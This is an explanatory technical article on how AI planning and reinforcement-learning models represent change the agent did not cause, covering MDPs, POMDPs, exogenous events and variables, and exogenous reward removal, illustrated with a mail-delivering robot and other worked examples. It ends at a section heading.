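# Environments That Change With or Without an AI System's Actions: Prediction, Control and Monitoring

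## Environments that change by themselves: the basic terms

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a cleaning robot, a program that trades shares, or a language model that reads and answers someone's email. Its environment is everything outside it. Most environments in which people want to use agents also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Mail arrives, prices move, machines break down, and other people and programs make changes, often where the agent can't see them. An agent will misjudge the effects of its actions if it assumes it caused every change, and it will act on outdated information if it assumes nothing has changed since it last checked. The people who supervise an agent also have to work out which changes it made.

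Researchers in planning, control theory and reinforcement learning (machine learning from numerical rewards) have studied such environments for decades. These fields share a small set of terms, and the example of a robot that fetches the mail illustrates most of them.

### The mail robot

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of a robot working in an office building. The robot moves one location at a time, clockwise or counterclockwise, around a ring made up of the mailroom, the coffee room, the user's office, the hallway and the laboratory. It can pick up and deliver mail, fetch coffee, and tidy the lab. Other changes happen without any action by the robot: mail arrives, the user asks for coffee, and the lab gets messier.

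At each time step, if the mailbox is empty, mail arrives with probability 0.2, wherever the robot is. The mail stays in the box until the robot picks it up. The robot can detect mail only in the mailroom, where its sensor detects waiting mail 92% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the box is empty. Anywhere else, the sensor always reports no mail.

The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. If only the robot's location and the mailbox matter, there are ten states, because the robot can be in any of five locations and mail may or may not be waiting. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, such as moving clockwise. An *observation* is what its sensors return. A robot in the lab may observe its exact location but nothing about the mailbox. The mailbox is then *hidden state*, the part of the state that the observations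 do not reveal.

The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, for example one point for handing the user a letter and zero for everything else. The agent's task is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time.

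The state must contain enough information that, once someone knows it, knowing the past would not improve their predictions. This is called the Markov property. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it is a property of the model, not of the system being modelled. If the next step depends on the last two, the modeller can include both in the state, which restores the property but makes the model larger.

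### Two standard models

Put together, these pieces make a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in a state it can see. In the notation of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it is

MDP = (S, A, T, R), where T(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a).

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition function and R the reward function. The expression on the right is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

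A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is the same thing with a layer of observations between the agent and the state:

POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), where O(s′, a, o) = Pr(o | s′, a).

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. For the mail robot, the 92% and 5% figures are values of O. If the robot always knew whether mail was waiting, an MDP would describe its situation. Because it doesn't, describing its situation requires a POMDP, and the robot has to act on a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state of the world.

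Both formulas use the transition function T to represent all change, including change the agent did not cause. Suppose the robot is in the office, the mailbox is empty, and the robot moves one place along. If its wheels never slip, T has two entries for this move. The robot ends up one place along in both, but the mailbox is still empty with probability 0.8 and has mail in it with probability 0.2. These probabilities combine the effect of the robot's move with the chance that mail arrives. Boutilier and colleagues write that the transition probabilities for an action include the effects of any *exogenous events* in the same step, meaning events outside the agent's control that change the state.

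This is all the agent needs to choose an action, because what matters is where it will end up. But the model does not record what caused the change. In a hypothetical second building, no mail comes by itself, but the robot's wheels jolt a loose chute, so each move has a 0.2 chance of shaking a letter into the box. The entries for moving are still 0.8 and 0.2, even though the robot has no effect on the mail in the first building and is its only cause in the second.

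Designers of agents have usually separated knowledge of how the world changes by itself from knowledge of what the agent's actions do. A later edition of the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an automated taxi that has to keep track of cars it cannot currently see. To do this, the taxi needs to know that an overtaking car will generally be closer behind than it was a moment ago, and that turning the wheel clockwise turns the taxi to the right. An MDP can contain both facts, but only in combination. Some models list outside events separately and then combine them with the actions.

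### Doing nothing in a world that moves on

The two buildings differ in the result of *not* moving. To represent this, modellers often include a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one step, during which the environment may still change. In the original building, a no-op beside an empty mailbox leads to a full one with probability 0.2, as moving does. In the building with the loose chute, a no-op leaves the box empty.

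So a no-op is an ordinary action with its own transition probabilities, and it can have large consequences. If the mail robot starts with an empty box and does nothing for five steps, the probability that mail is waiting at the end is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A no-op also differs from standing still, because a driver who does nothing at 100 kilometres an hour keeps travelling at close to that speed and has to act to stop the car.

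The usual terms come from the first edition of the same textbook. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, call an environment *dynamic* for an agent if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and *static* otherwise. If the environment stays the same but the agent's score changes as time passes, they call it *semidynamic*. Chess without a clock is static, because the pieces don't move while a player thinks. Chess with a clock is semidynamic, because the pieces still don't move but the time spent thinking counts towards the result. Driving a taxi is dynamic, because the taxi and the other cars keep moving while the driver decides what to do.

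An environment can be static even if the agent does not cause every change in it. In chess, the opponent also changes the board, in ways the player does not control. The game counts as static only because the opponent does not move while the player is thinking. Chess with a clock counts as semidynamic only if the state leaves out the clock. Including the remaining time is reasonable, since a player who runs out of it loses, but the state then changes while the player thinks.

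The definition refers to time spent deliberating, but it also covers time spent doing nothing. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* says that an agent in a dynamic environment that has not yet decided "counts as deciding to do nothing", so slow deliberation is equivalent to a series of no-ops (actions that do nothing).

The plain MDP leaves this out. Kaelbling and colleagues describe it as a model of an agent interacting "synchronously" with the world, meaning that the agent receives the state and chooses an action before anything changes. The mail can arrive between decisions, but not during one. Developers train most language-model agents the same way. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, note that in the usual training tasks, such as coding and mathematics, the world pauses until the agent has acted. Their alternative is a loop in which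 the environment updates each time the model has generated a fixed amount of text. At each update, the environment applies the model's action if one is ready, or a "null" action if the model is still reasoning. In the arcade game Frogger, for example, the traffic keeps moving while the model considers when to cross.

That null action is a no-op, and it lets the ordinary model account for thinking time. It also shows that whether an environment is dynamic depends partly on the agent. The same traffic can be dynamic for a slow agent but practically static for a fast one. Schneider and colleagues observe that their real-time environment becomes synchronous if the interval is long enough, because the agent's model always finishes in time.

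### Random, hidden, or under new rules

An environment that changes by itself is easy to confuse with one that is random or partly hidden, or one whose rules change. Real environments tend to have several of these properties at once, but teachers of the subject treat them separately. For example, Helmert's (2026) university course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* gives students separate tests for whether the state stays the same while the agent chooses its next action, whether the present state and the next action fully determine the next state, and whether the agent can see the whole state.

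A fully visible conveyor belt that advances one place per step changes by itself but has none of the other properties. Its state changes even if the AI system does nothing, and anyone can predict the next state.

Randomness here means that the outcome of an action is uncertain. In one version of their example, Boutilier and colleagues give the robot unreliable wheels, so an attempt to move succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the robot where it was the other 10%. If that robot were in an empty building with no mail, no coffee requests and a lab that stays tidy, the outcomes of its moves would still be uncertain, but nothing would change while it did nothing. People confuse randomness with self-driven change because both appear in the transition function as probabilities. A 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of mail are written the same way, although only the slip depends on the robot's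 trying to move.

Solitaire is the textbook's example of a game whose rules the player knows but whose cards are partly hidden. The shuffle fixes the order of the cards before play begins, and no card moves until the player moves it, though turning one over feels like chance. Russell and Norvig point out more generally that a deterministic environment can appear nondeterministic to an agent that cannot see all of it. Similarly, a static environment can seem to have changed when the agent has only seen more of it. An agent that opens a folder and finds an unfamiliar file cannot tell from that alone whether the file is new.

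An environment is *non-stationary* when its rules, meaning its transition function or reward function, change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stationary rules as an assumption of the standard MDP, separate from the assumption that the agent can see the full state. A sliding-tile puzzle on a screen has this property alone if its arrow keys swap directions at noon. The whole board is visible, each key press has one certain result, and no tile moves until the player presses something, but the key press that was right just before noon is wrong just after it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) distinguishes several varieties of change, including changes in what an action does, as in the puzzle, changes in the reward, and gradual drift in how the environment behaves.

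The mail robot's environment is stationary even though the state of the mailbox keeps changing, because the rule that governs those changes stays the same. For example, the probability that mail arrives is 0.2 today and will still be 0.2 next month.

This last distinction is the least firm of the three because it depends on what the model includes in the state. Suppose that no mail comes on Sundays. If the state contains only the robot's location and the mailbox, the transition function changes from day to day, so the model is non-stationary. If the state also includes the day of the week, one fixed rule covers the whole week. If the robot has no calendar, the day becomes hidden state and the problem becomes a POMDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as a legitimate view of non-stationarity in general, in which the underlying physics of the world may never change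 and apparent changes in the rules may come from something the agent cannot observe.

The modeller therefore has some choice about where to draw the line. But treating a change of rules as part of the hidden state helps only if someone can specify the hidden variable and how it behaves. This is easy for Sundays and much harder for an unforeseen reorganisation of the postal service.

These terms leave open what an agent should do about change it did not cause. One question is how much of that change the agent can predict. The mail robot cannot know at which step a letter will come, but it can know the odds. A second question is how much the agent can control. The robot has no influence over whether mail arrives, but it has a good deal of influence over how long the mail lies in the box. A third question is how much of what happened the user should attribute to the agent. If the user walks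 into the mailroom and finds the box empty, the robot may have emptied it, a colleague may have got there first, or no mail may have come.

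## How a model represents events the agent did not cause

Most early planning programs could not represent events the agent did not cause, such as mail arriving. They stored a list of facts about the world. Each action changed some of those facts, and the rest stayed the same.

### The assumption that nothing else changes

The assumption solved a real difficulty, which is that a program reasoning about an action needs information about what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Otherwise it can't infer that the lab is still tidy after the robot has fetched coffee. Boutilier and colleagues' full version of the mail robot example has seven actions and describes the world by six features: the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab, whether mail is waiting, whether the user is waiting for coffee, whether the robot is carrying mail, and whether it is carrying coffee. In 33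 of the 42 pairs of an action and a feature, the action does not affect the feature.

Since 1969, researchers have used the term *frame problem* for the challenge of expressing everything an action does not change without listing it item by item. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, solves it with a convention called the persistence assumption. An action's description mentions only what changes, and whatever it doesn't mention stays as it was.

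Besides keeping descriptions short, the assumption lets a planner predict a plan's final state exactly, provided it knows the starting state and every action works as described. The agent can then carry out the whole plan without observing the environment along the way.

A single exogenous event can break such a plan. Suppose the user wants every letter delivered and the mailbox empty. The robot has just emptied the box, and its remaining plan is to move to the hallway, move to the office and hand over the mail. None of these actions changes the mailbox, so the planner predicts that the box will still be empty at the end. If mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, the box will be empty with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The robot won't check the box, because its plan treats the box as certain to be empty.

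Sometimes an agent must prevent a change it can foresee. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, describes Nell, who is tied to a railway track with a train approaching, and a problem-solving program called Dudley. Dudley deduces that the train will hit Nell and adds a rescue plan to its model of the future. In that model the train no longer hits her, so Dudley deletes the plan as unjustified, which puts Nell in danger again. Depending on the details, Dudley might loop forever or conclude that Nell is safe without help. McDermott attributes the problem to the underlying logic, a version of the situation calculus (a formal language for reasoning about sequences of actions), because it could not express that something will happen *unless* the agent acts.

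Reiter (1996), in *Natural actions, concurrency and continuous time in the situation calculus*, extended that language to events that nature brings about. Under the rule given in the chapter *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, an agent may perform or withhold its own actions, but a natural action must occur at its predicted time unless an earlier action prevents it. A falling ball must bounce when it reaches the floor unless someone catches it first. Likewise, the train hits Nell at the predicted time unless Dudley moves her before then. Anything that no action changes still persists. A contribution to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) lists natural actions, such as falling objects and bus schedules, among the extensions that an existing solution to the frame problem can accommodate.

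Natural actions suit events that follow a known law or a timetable, but the robot's mail arrives at times that can't be predicted exactly, so the model needs to represent how likely it is to arrive.

### Merging events with actions, or keeping them apart

Boutilier and colleagues distinguish two ways of modelling events the agent did not cause. An *implicit-event model* includes their effects in the transition probabilities of each action, such as the 0.8 and 0.2 for the robot's move in the previous section. An *explicit-event model* describes the move and the arrival of mail separately, then combines them.

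An explicit-event model needs a transition matrix for each action and each event taken alone, the probability of each event in each state, and a rule for combining them. A transition matrix is a table of probabilities with a row for each present state and a column for each next state.

Take the mailbox by itself, with the states *empty* and *full* in that order. Both rows of the matrix for mail arriving are (0, 1), because the box is full afterwards whatever it was before. The probability of arrival is 0.2 if the box is empty. Boutilier and colleagues set it to 0 if the box is already full, to keep the example simple. The *effective* event matrix builds these probabilities in:

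P̂ₑ = E · Pₑ + (I − E)

Pₑ is the matrix for the event alone. E has the event's probability in each state along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. Each row of the result is therefore a weighted average of the outcomes with and without the event. The row for an empty box is 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.2), and the row for a full box is (0, 1).

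Now suppose that the robot with unreliable wheels is in the office, the box is empty, and the robot tries to move to the lab. The move alone succeeds with probability 0.9. Combining it with the effective event matrix gives four possible results:

| | Box empty | Box full |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the lab | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Robot still in the office | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

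These are the nonzero entries in one row of the implicit-event model. Anyone with the separate parts can build the merged model this way, and planning algorithms usually use the merged form.

The separate parts can be much shorter to write down. Joshi, Khardon and colleagues, in *Solving Relational MDPs with Exogenous Events and Additive Rewards*, model a company that restocks its shops by truck. At each step, a customer arrives at each shop with probability 0.4, independently of the other shops, and empties it if it has stock. With ten stocked shops, one truck action can lead to 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible next states, but a single rule about customers applied to each shop describes them all.

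### When an action and an event coincide

Combining the robot's move with the arrival of mail was easy because neither affects the other. Combining a pickup with an arrival is harder because the result depends on which happens first. Suppose the robot reaches into an empty box in the same time step that a letter arrives. If the letter arrives before the pickup, the robot leaves with it; otherwise the robot leaves with nothing and the letter stays in the box.

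One simple rule is that the action always comes first and the events follow, in any order, provided their order makes no difference. With rows for present states, the matrices then multiply from left to right:

P = Pₐ · P̂₁ · P̂₂ · … · P̂ₙ

Pₐ is the matrix for the action alone. Boutilier and colleagues print the product with Pₐ at the right-hand end. That order is correct if columns stand for present states, but they define their matrices with rows for present states, so the printed formula would put the events before the action. The order makes no difference for the robot's moves, but it does for a pickup. Considering only whether the box is empty or full, both rows of the pickup matrix are (1, 0), because a pickup always leaves the box empty. A box that starts empty ends up full with probability 0.2 if the action comes first, but is certain to end up empty if the event comes first.

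If a letter can come at any moment in the step, neither order is always right, so the modeller has to give each a probability. Younes's *Extending PDDL to Model Stochastic Decision Processes*, which adds chance and outside events to a standard planning language, makes all orders equally likely. The robot at the empty box then has a 10% chance of taking a new letter and a 10% chance of leaving one behind.

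Boutilier and colleagues also describe a case that no choice of order can handle. A glass of water stands on a table, and the water spills if only one side of the table rises, whether the robot or something else lifts it. If the robot lifts one side while something else lifts the other, the water stays in the glass. Putting the two events in sequence means one side rises first, so the model predicts a spill whichever order it uses.

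*Time, Concurrency, and Processes* discusses a duel with the same difficulty. Only a living duellist can shoot, so one person dies if the shots come in sequence, but both die if they fire at once. The chapter handles this by treating a set of simultaneous actions as one step. The modeller then has to consider which sets are possible, since an object can't start moving both left and right at once. With n possible events, there are 2ⁿ combinations for each action, and in the worst case each combination needs its own description.

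### Events in continuous time

Younes argues that simultaneity is almost always an artefact of dividing time into steps. In continuous time, the probability that two events happen at the same instant is zero, so the model only has to determine which comes first.

In one of Younes's examples, an agent without an umbrella is trying to leave an office and may get wet in the rain. The move happens at an average rate of 3 per unit of time and the wetting at a rate of 2, both with exponentially distributed delays. The first of the two events therefore occurs at a rate of 5, and it is the move with probability 3/5, or 0.6. A modeller can merge the two into a single action with a rate of 5, which moves the agent with probability 0.6 and wets it with probability 0.4. The result is again an implicit-event model.

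The merger works because exponential delays are *memoryless*, meaning that the remaining wait has the same distribution however long the agent has already waited. Many real delays are not memoryless. Suppose a move takes between 0 and 6 units of time, all equally likely, and the agent gets wet after 3 units, while still moving. The move now has between 0 and 3 units left. For an agent that is already wet and just setting out, it has between 0 and 6 units left. The model puts both agents in the same state because they are wet and in the same place, even though the time they have left is distributed differently.

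A *generalised semi-Markov process* gives each event its own clock. The model specifies which events are possible in each state, how long each takes to occur once it becomes possible, and what state it leads to. If a different event happens first and leaves an event possible, that event's clock keeps running instead of restarting. When an agent can choose some of the events as actions, the model becomes a decision process. Younes finds no reasonable way to fold outside events into the actions when delays have this general form.

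Continuous time alone is not enough to model what happens to the glass of water, because lifting a table takes time and two lifts can overlap. *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* represents a lasting action as an instantaneous start and end with a process running in between. This can describe a door with a spring handle, which opens only if someone pushes it while holding the handle down. A model of the table could likewise record which sides are rising and what each combination does to the glass.

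Robots can also learn explicit-event models from experience. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated robot a model of its own actions and has it learn the outside processes, such as a kettle heating up. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect. The robot can do something else while the water heats, or choose a no-op that lasts until something changes. The model keeps the persistence assumption as a learned weight in favour of each fact staying as it was. Across five tabletop environments, the learned models outperformed a range of alternatives. The paper calls a process exogenous even if the robot started it, for example by switching on the kettle.

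### When the odds themselves change

In all these models, the rules governing outside events stay fixed. In practice, the probabilities of these events often change, as with the Sunday post in the previous section, where adding the day of the week to the state made the rule fixed again. Choi, Yeung and Zhang apply this idea in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* to cases where the agent cannot see the added variable.

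Their example is a lift in an office building. Passengers follow one pattern in the morning rush, another in the evening rush and a third at other times. Each pattern is a *mode*, with its own transition and reward functions. The controller sees the lift's position and the buttons people have pressed, but it has to infer the mode from them. The mode changes by itself, and nothing the lift does affects it. A *hidden-mode* model combines the two kinds of change:

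Pr(n, s′ | m, s, a) = X(m, n) · Yₘ(s, a, s′)

X(m, n) is the probability of switching from mode m to mode n, and Yₘ is the transition function that applies in mode m. The action a appears only in Yₘ.

Every hidden-mode model is also a POMDP in which each hidden state is a pair of a mode and a visible state, but the hidden-mode model needs fewer parameters than a general POMDP. Choi and colleagues test it on roadworks where cars from two directions share one lane, with 8 visible states, 3 traffic patterns and 2 possible signals. By their formulas, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the general POMDP has 1,152. The hidden-mode model improved faster as data accumulated and took less computing time to learn. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, the general method did not finish in a reasonable time.

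The model assumes that the designer knows how many modes there are and that the agent's actions do not affect the mode. It would therefore fit the lift badly if the lift's delays made people take the stairs. Choi and colleagues say that learning is impossible if the environment's rules change with no regularity.

Some conditions change gradually instead of switching between modes. In *Faster Policy Adaptation in Environments with Exogeneity*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) replace the mode with a hidden quantity that varies continuously. They prove that adding this quantity to the observations turns the changing transition function into a fixed one, provided the agent estimates the quantity accurately. Most of the paper is about how to make that estimate.

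An event may be too rare for a modeller to estimate even a fixed probability. In *A Flexible Approach to Modeling Unpredictable Events in MDPs*, Witwicki, Melo and colleagues give the example of fires in a coffee room, which a surveillance robot has to respond to. A modeller could add causes such as faulty wiring, humidity and whether the coffee machine is on, but the robot may be unable to observe them, and they have causes of their own. Witwicki and colleagues show that the model can leave out these hidden causes without predicting any worse if the causes develop independently of everything else and affect the robot's situation only through the fire. The model may then have to keep the whole history of the robot's observations. Where the probabilities remain uncertain, it uses upper and lower bounds instead of a single invented number.

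### What the merged probabilities leave out

An implicit-event model gives the same predictions as the explicit-event model underlying it, but only the explicit-event model records what caused a change. In an explicit-event model of the two buildings from the previous section, the 0.2 appears in the event's probability for the ordinary building and in the action's matrix for the building with the loose chute.

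Comparing the robot's actions with a no-op distinguishes those two buildings, but this does not always work. In a third building, mail arrives by itself while the robot stays still. When the robot moves, its vibration jams the mail slot and, with probability 0.2, shakes a letter out of a chute. The merged model for this building has the same entries as the one for the ordinary building, including those for the no-op, even though the robot causes every delivery that happens while it moves.

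Merging can also hurt planning when a neural network learns the model from images. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compress each image into an internal state and predict how that state will change. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, Shi and colleagues found that moving only the outside objects changed the internal state even though the agent and its goal stayed in place. By their measure, outside objects accounted for 38% as much variation as the agent's own movement did. Some planners choose actions by how close the predicted state is to the goal, so they can wrongly count this variation as progress or a setback.

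Shi and colleagues trained a network to separate changes the agent caused from changes it did not. Using the separated parts to correct the planner's estimates raised the planner's success rate in MiniGrid from 78.8% to 82.4%. They made the training data by pairing each of four agent trajectories with each of four trajectories of outside objects in the same scene, so that one could stay fixed while the other varied. This is easy in a simulator, but an agent in a real building sees each moment only once, with the effects of its own action and everyone else's combined.

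## Which parts of the world an agent can influence

The robot can't control when mail arrives, but it can empty the mailbox, so an exogenous event can change something that the agent also influences. To work out what an agent can influence, researchers classify parts of the state as well as events. An *exogenous variable* is a part of the state whose future the agent's actions cannot affect, and an *endogenous variable* is a part that they can affect. All six features in the full mail robot example are endogenous, because the robot can change each of them. The day of the week would be exogenous if the model included it.

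### A causal definition

Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, make this idea exact. Let X be a set of state variables, Aₜ the action at time t, and H the last time step in the model. X is *causally exogenous* if, for every time t and every action a,

Pr(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_H | Xₜ, do(Aₜ = a)) = Pr(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_H | Xₜ)

The *do* means that someone sets the action to a, instead of observing that the agent chose it. Seeing someone pack an umbrella is evidence that it will rain, but making them pack one does not change the chance of rain. If setting the action never changes the probabilities for the future of X, the agent has no influence on X.

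The equation covers the whole future of X, so delayed and indirect effects count. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Trimponias and Dietterich show that X is causally exogenous exactly when no chain of arrows leads from any action to a later value of X. Whether X is exogenous depends on how much time the model covers. Planting a tree affects how much shade there is in ten years, but in a model that covers one month, the shade is exogenous.

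Tracing every chain of arrows up to the last step is laborious, so Trimponias and Dietterich also give a condition on a single step. Let E be all the state variables outside X, and let a prime mark the value at the next step. The transition function must then factorise as

Pr(X′, E′ | X, E, A) = Pr(X′ | X) · Pr(E′ | X, E, A, X′)

The first factor means that only the present X helps to predict the next X. The second allows E′ to depend on everything, including X′. The exogenous part can therefore influence the endogenous part, but the endogenous part cannot influence the exogenous part. In a mobile phone network, for example, the number of customers near a mast affects how well its settings work, but the settings do not affect where the customers go.

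A variable that the agent cannot influence can still fail this condition by itself. Suppose tomorrow's rain depends on today's air pressure. If X contains only rain, the factorisation fails because pressure belongs to E and helps to predict X′. The factorisation holds once X includes pressure as well. An algorithm that tests variables one at a time can therefore reject a variable that belongs in the exogenous set.

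The largest exogenous set is, however, unique. If two sets satisfy the factorisation, so does their union, because no arrow leads into either set from the action or from a variable outside both. Two different largest sets would therefore have a union larger than either, which is a contradiction.

### What data can establish

An agent that doesn't have a causal diagram has to look for exogenous variables in its records of states and actions. The factorisation suggests a test, which is whether

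I(X′; E, A | X) = 0

The quantity on the left is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing E and A improves a prediction of X′ when X is already known. Trimponias and Dietterich prove that the factorisation holds if this quantity is zero in unlimited data from an agent that visits every state and tries every action in each one.

This makes X *statistically* exogenous, which is weaker than causally exogenous. In the third building from the previous section, moving jams the mail slot but shakes letters out of a chute with the same probability of 0.2. For a robot that can only move or stay still, the mailbox is therefore statistically exogenous, although a chain of arrows leads to it from moving. Even forcing the robot to move in an experiment would give the same 0.2. The proof linking the causal definition to the diagram therefore requires the equation to hold for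 every possible assignment of probabilities to the arrows, including those where the effects of moving don't cancel.

Trimponias and Dietterich infer causal exogeneity from statistical exogeneity by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the causal diagram implies it. This assumption rules out coincidences like the one with the chute. It is false in that building, and no amount of data on moves and letters would reveal this.

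Real data can also fail to show what an agent controls for more ordinary reasons. The agents in Trimponias and Dietterich's experiments start by acting at random but gradually settle into a policy, so they stop trying some actions. Efroni, Foster and colleagues point out in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) that an action may have a large effect on a variable only in a state that takes careful planning to reach. The agent then has to explore well to find out what it controls, but it can't explore well without already knowing this. Distinguishing a very small effect from no effect may also take an impractical amount of data.

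### Removing rewards the agent cannot affect

Knowing which variables are exogenous can make learning much faster. Consider a hypothetical phone mast with two settings, A and B, and a reward of minus the number of customers with a slow connection. A football match brings a crowd on half of all days:

| | Quiet day | Match day |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | −2 | −37 |
| Setting B | −5 | −40 |

On any given day, setting A is better than setting B by 3. But an agent that tries A on a match day and B on a quiet day gets −37 and −5, which makes B look far better. The agent has to average each setting's results over many days before the effect of the crowds cancels out.

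Trimponias and Dietterich assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, R = R_exo(X) + R_end, where only the second part can depend on E and the action. The expected total reward of a policy is then

E[Σ γᵗ R_exo(Xₜ)] + E[Σ γᵗ R_end]

where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. No policy affects X, so the first term is the same for every policy. Whichever policy maximises the second term therefore also maximises the total, and the agent can learn from R_end alone. It still needs to observe X, because the best setting may depend on the crowd.

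In practice, the agent collects experience as usual, fits a model that predicts the reward from X alone, and then learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. If it has tried both settings equally often, the prediction is −3.5 for a quiet day and −38.5 for a match day. Subtracting these leaves +1.5 for setting A and −1.5 for setting B on either kind of day. The prediction includes some of the effect of the settings, but this does no harm, because subtracting any function of X changes every policy's total by the same amount.

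The gain in speed comes from the lower variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of N trials is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ Var(total reward) / (δε²)

Under setting A, the reward has a variance of about 306, so by the inequality, about 6,125 trials are enough for the sample average to be within 1 of the true average with 95% probability. After the subtraction, the reward under setting A is always the same, so one trial is enough.

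Removing the exogenous reward does not always reduce the variance. It does so only if

Var(exogenous total) > −2 Cov(exogenous total, endogenous total)

If the exogenous reward tends to be high when the endogenous reward is low, the two partly cancel, and the full reward can vary less than the endogenous reward alone. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, built a test problem like this, where the left side of the inequality was 0.235 and the right side was 0.388. As they expected, an agent learned more slowly when they removed the true exogenous reward. Their algorithms avoided the slowdown because they found additional exogenous variation that the researchers had not known about.

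### Results in a phone network and in larger simulations

Dietterich and colleagues also applied the method to data from a real network. They built a simulator by joining segments of five days of hourly records from 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which a user could switch to another frequency band, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. It observed five features, including the number of active users and the quality of the radio channel. Agents that learned from the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. An agent that learned from the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

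The later experiments by Trimponias and Dietterich used artificial problems in which the agent observed only mixtures of the underlying variables, so the algorithm had to separate them first. On the largest problem in their main set, with 25 exogenous and 25 endogenous variables, their methods needed about 40 policy updates to reach a level of performance that ordinary reinforcement learning had only about half reached after 65. They did not run ordinary reinforcement learning until it reached the same level, but extending its learning curve in a straight line gives an estimate of 132 updates.

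In that problem, the best algorithms found 49 exogenous dimensions instead of the expected 25. Trimponias and Dietterich explain that the agent had a single control, which moved all 25 endogenous variables by the same amount. It could push the state in only one direction. Similarly, a heater that warms two identical rooms equally can change their average temperature but not the difference between them. Counting the variables that respond to an agent can greatly overstate how much it controls.

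The method's algorithms look only for exogenous variables that are linear combinations of the observed ones, and they use a measure based on correlation instead of mutual information. In one strongly nonlinear problem, the algorithm that Trimponias and Dietterich generally recommend found an average of 3.6 exogenous dimensions, but it found 9 after they loosened its tolerance. Trimponias and Dietterich also say it is unclear how often real rewards contain a separate exogenous part. If setting A helped a fixed share of customers instead of always helping three, its benefit would grow with the crowd, and subtracting a prediction based on the crowd would leave some of this variation in the reward.

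### How much experience an agent needs

Two theoretical results seem to conflict on which part of the world makes learning hard. Efroni and colleagues find that the difficulty depends on the part the agent can control, while Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, find that it depends on the part the agent can't control.

Efroni and colleagues consider exogenous variables that have no bearing on the task, such as the movements of birds flying over a person who is walking along a forest trail. The birds move in complicated patterns over time, but the walker can ignore them. Suppose the state has d variables with S possible values each, and at most k of them are endogenous, but the agent doesn't know which ones. An ordinary algorithm that treats every combination of values as a separate state needs an amount of experience that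 grows with Sᵈ. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm needs an amount that grows polynomially with Sᵏ and with the logarithm of d. With 100 two-valued variables, three of them endogenous, there are 2¹⁰⁰ full states (about 10³⁰) but only eight combinations of the endogenous variables.

The algorithm builds up a set of policies that can reach each controllable situation, without trying to identify every endogenous variable. These policies respond only to endogenous variables, because a policy that reacted to the birds would link the birds to the walker's path and make the data harder to interpret.

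In the problems that Maran and colleagues study, the exogenous part matters. A trader, for example, cannot choose the share price but has to take it into account. The trader knows exactly how buying or selling affects its own holdings. Maran and colleagues assume that the agent always knows the controllable part this well, so it only has to learn the exogenous part.

They judge an algorithm by its *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. Let S_X and S_E be the numbers of exogenous and endogenous states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the main term in the regret bound is H²√(S_X · S_E · A · K) for a standard algorithm and H²√(S_X · K) for theirs. They also prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(S_X · K).

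An agent can learn from less experience when some variables are exogenous, for two reasons. First, the agent doesn't have to explore to learn about those variables, because the price moves the same way whatever the trader does. Second, the agent can reuse each observation. After seeing one price change, the trader can work out what it would have gained or lost with any other holding and any other trade. In one of Maran and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to sell up to 100 shares, with 1,000 possible prices. The agent that reused its observations learned a good policy within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while standard Q-learning, which updates its estimates only for the situation it has just visited, improved slowly.

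The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| | Efroni and colleagues | Maran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exogenous part matter to the task? | No | Yes |
| Does the agent already know how the controllable part behaves? | No | Yes |
| Main driver of the cost of learning | Size of the controllable part | Size of the exogenous part |

In both cases, the agent has to learn whatever it needs to know but doesn't yet. An agent that has to learn how both parts behave doesn't get the full benefit of either case.

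### Finding the controllable part by guessing the action

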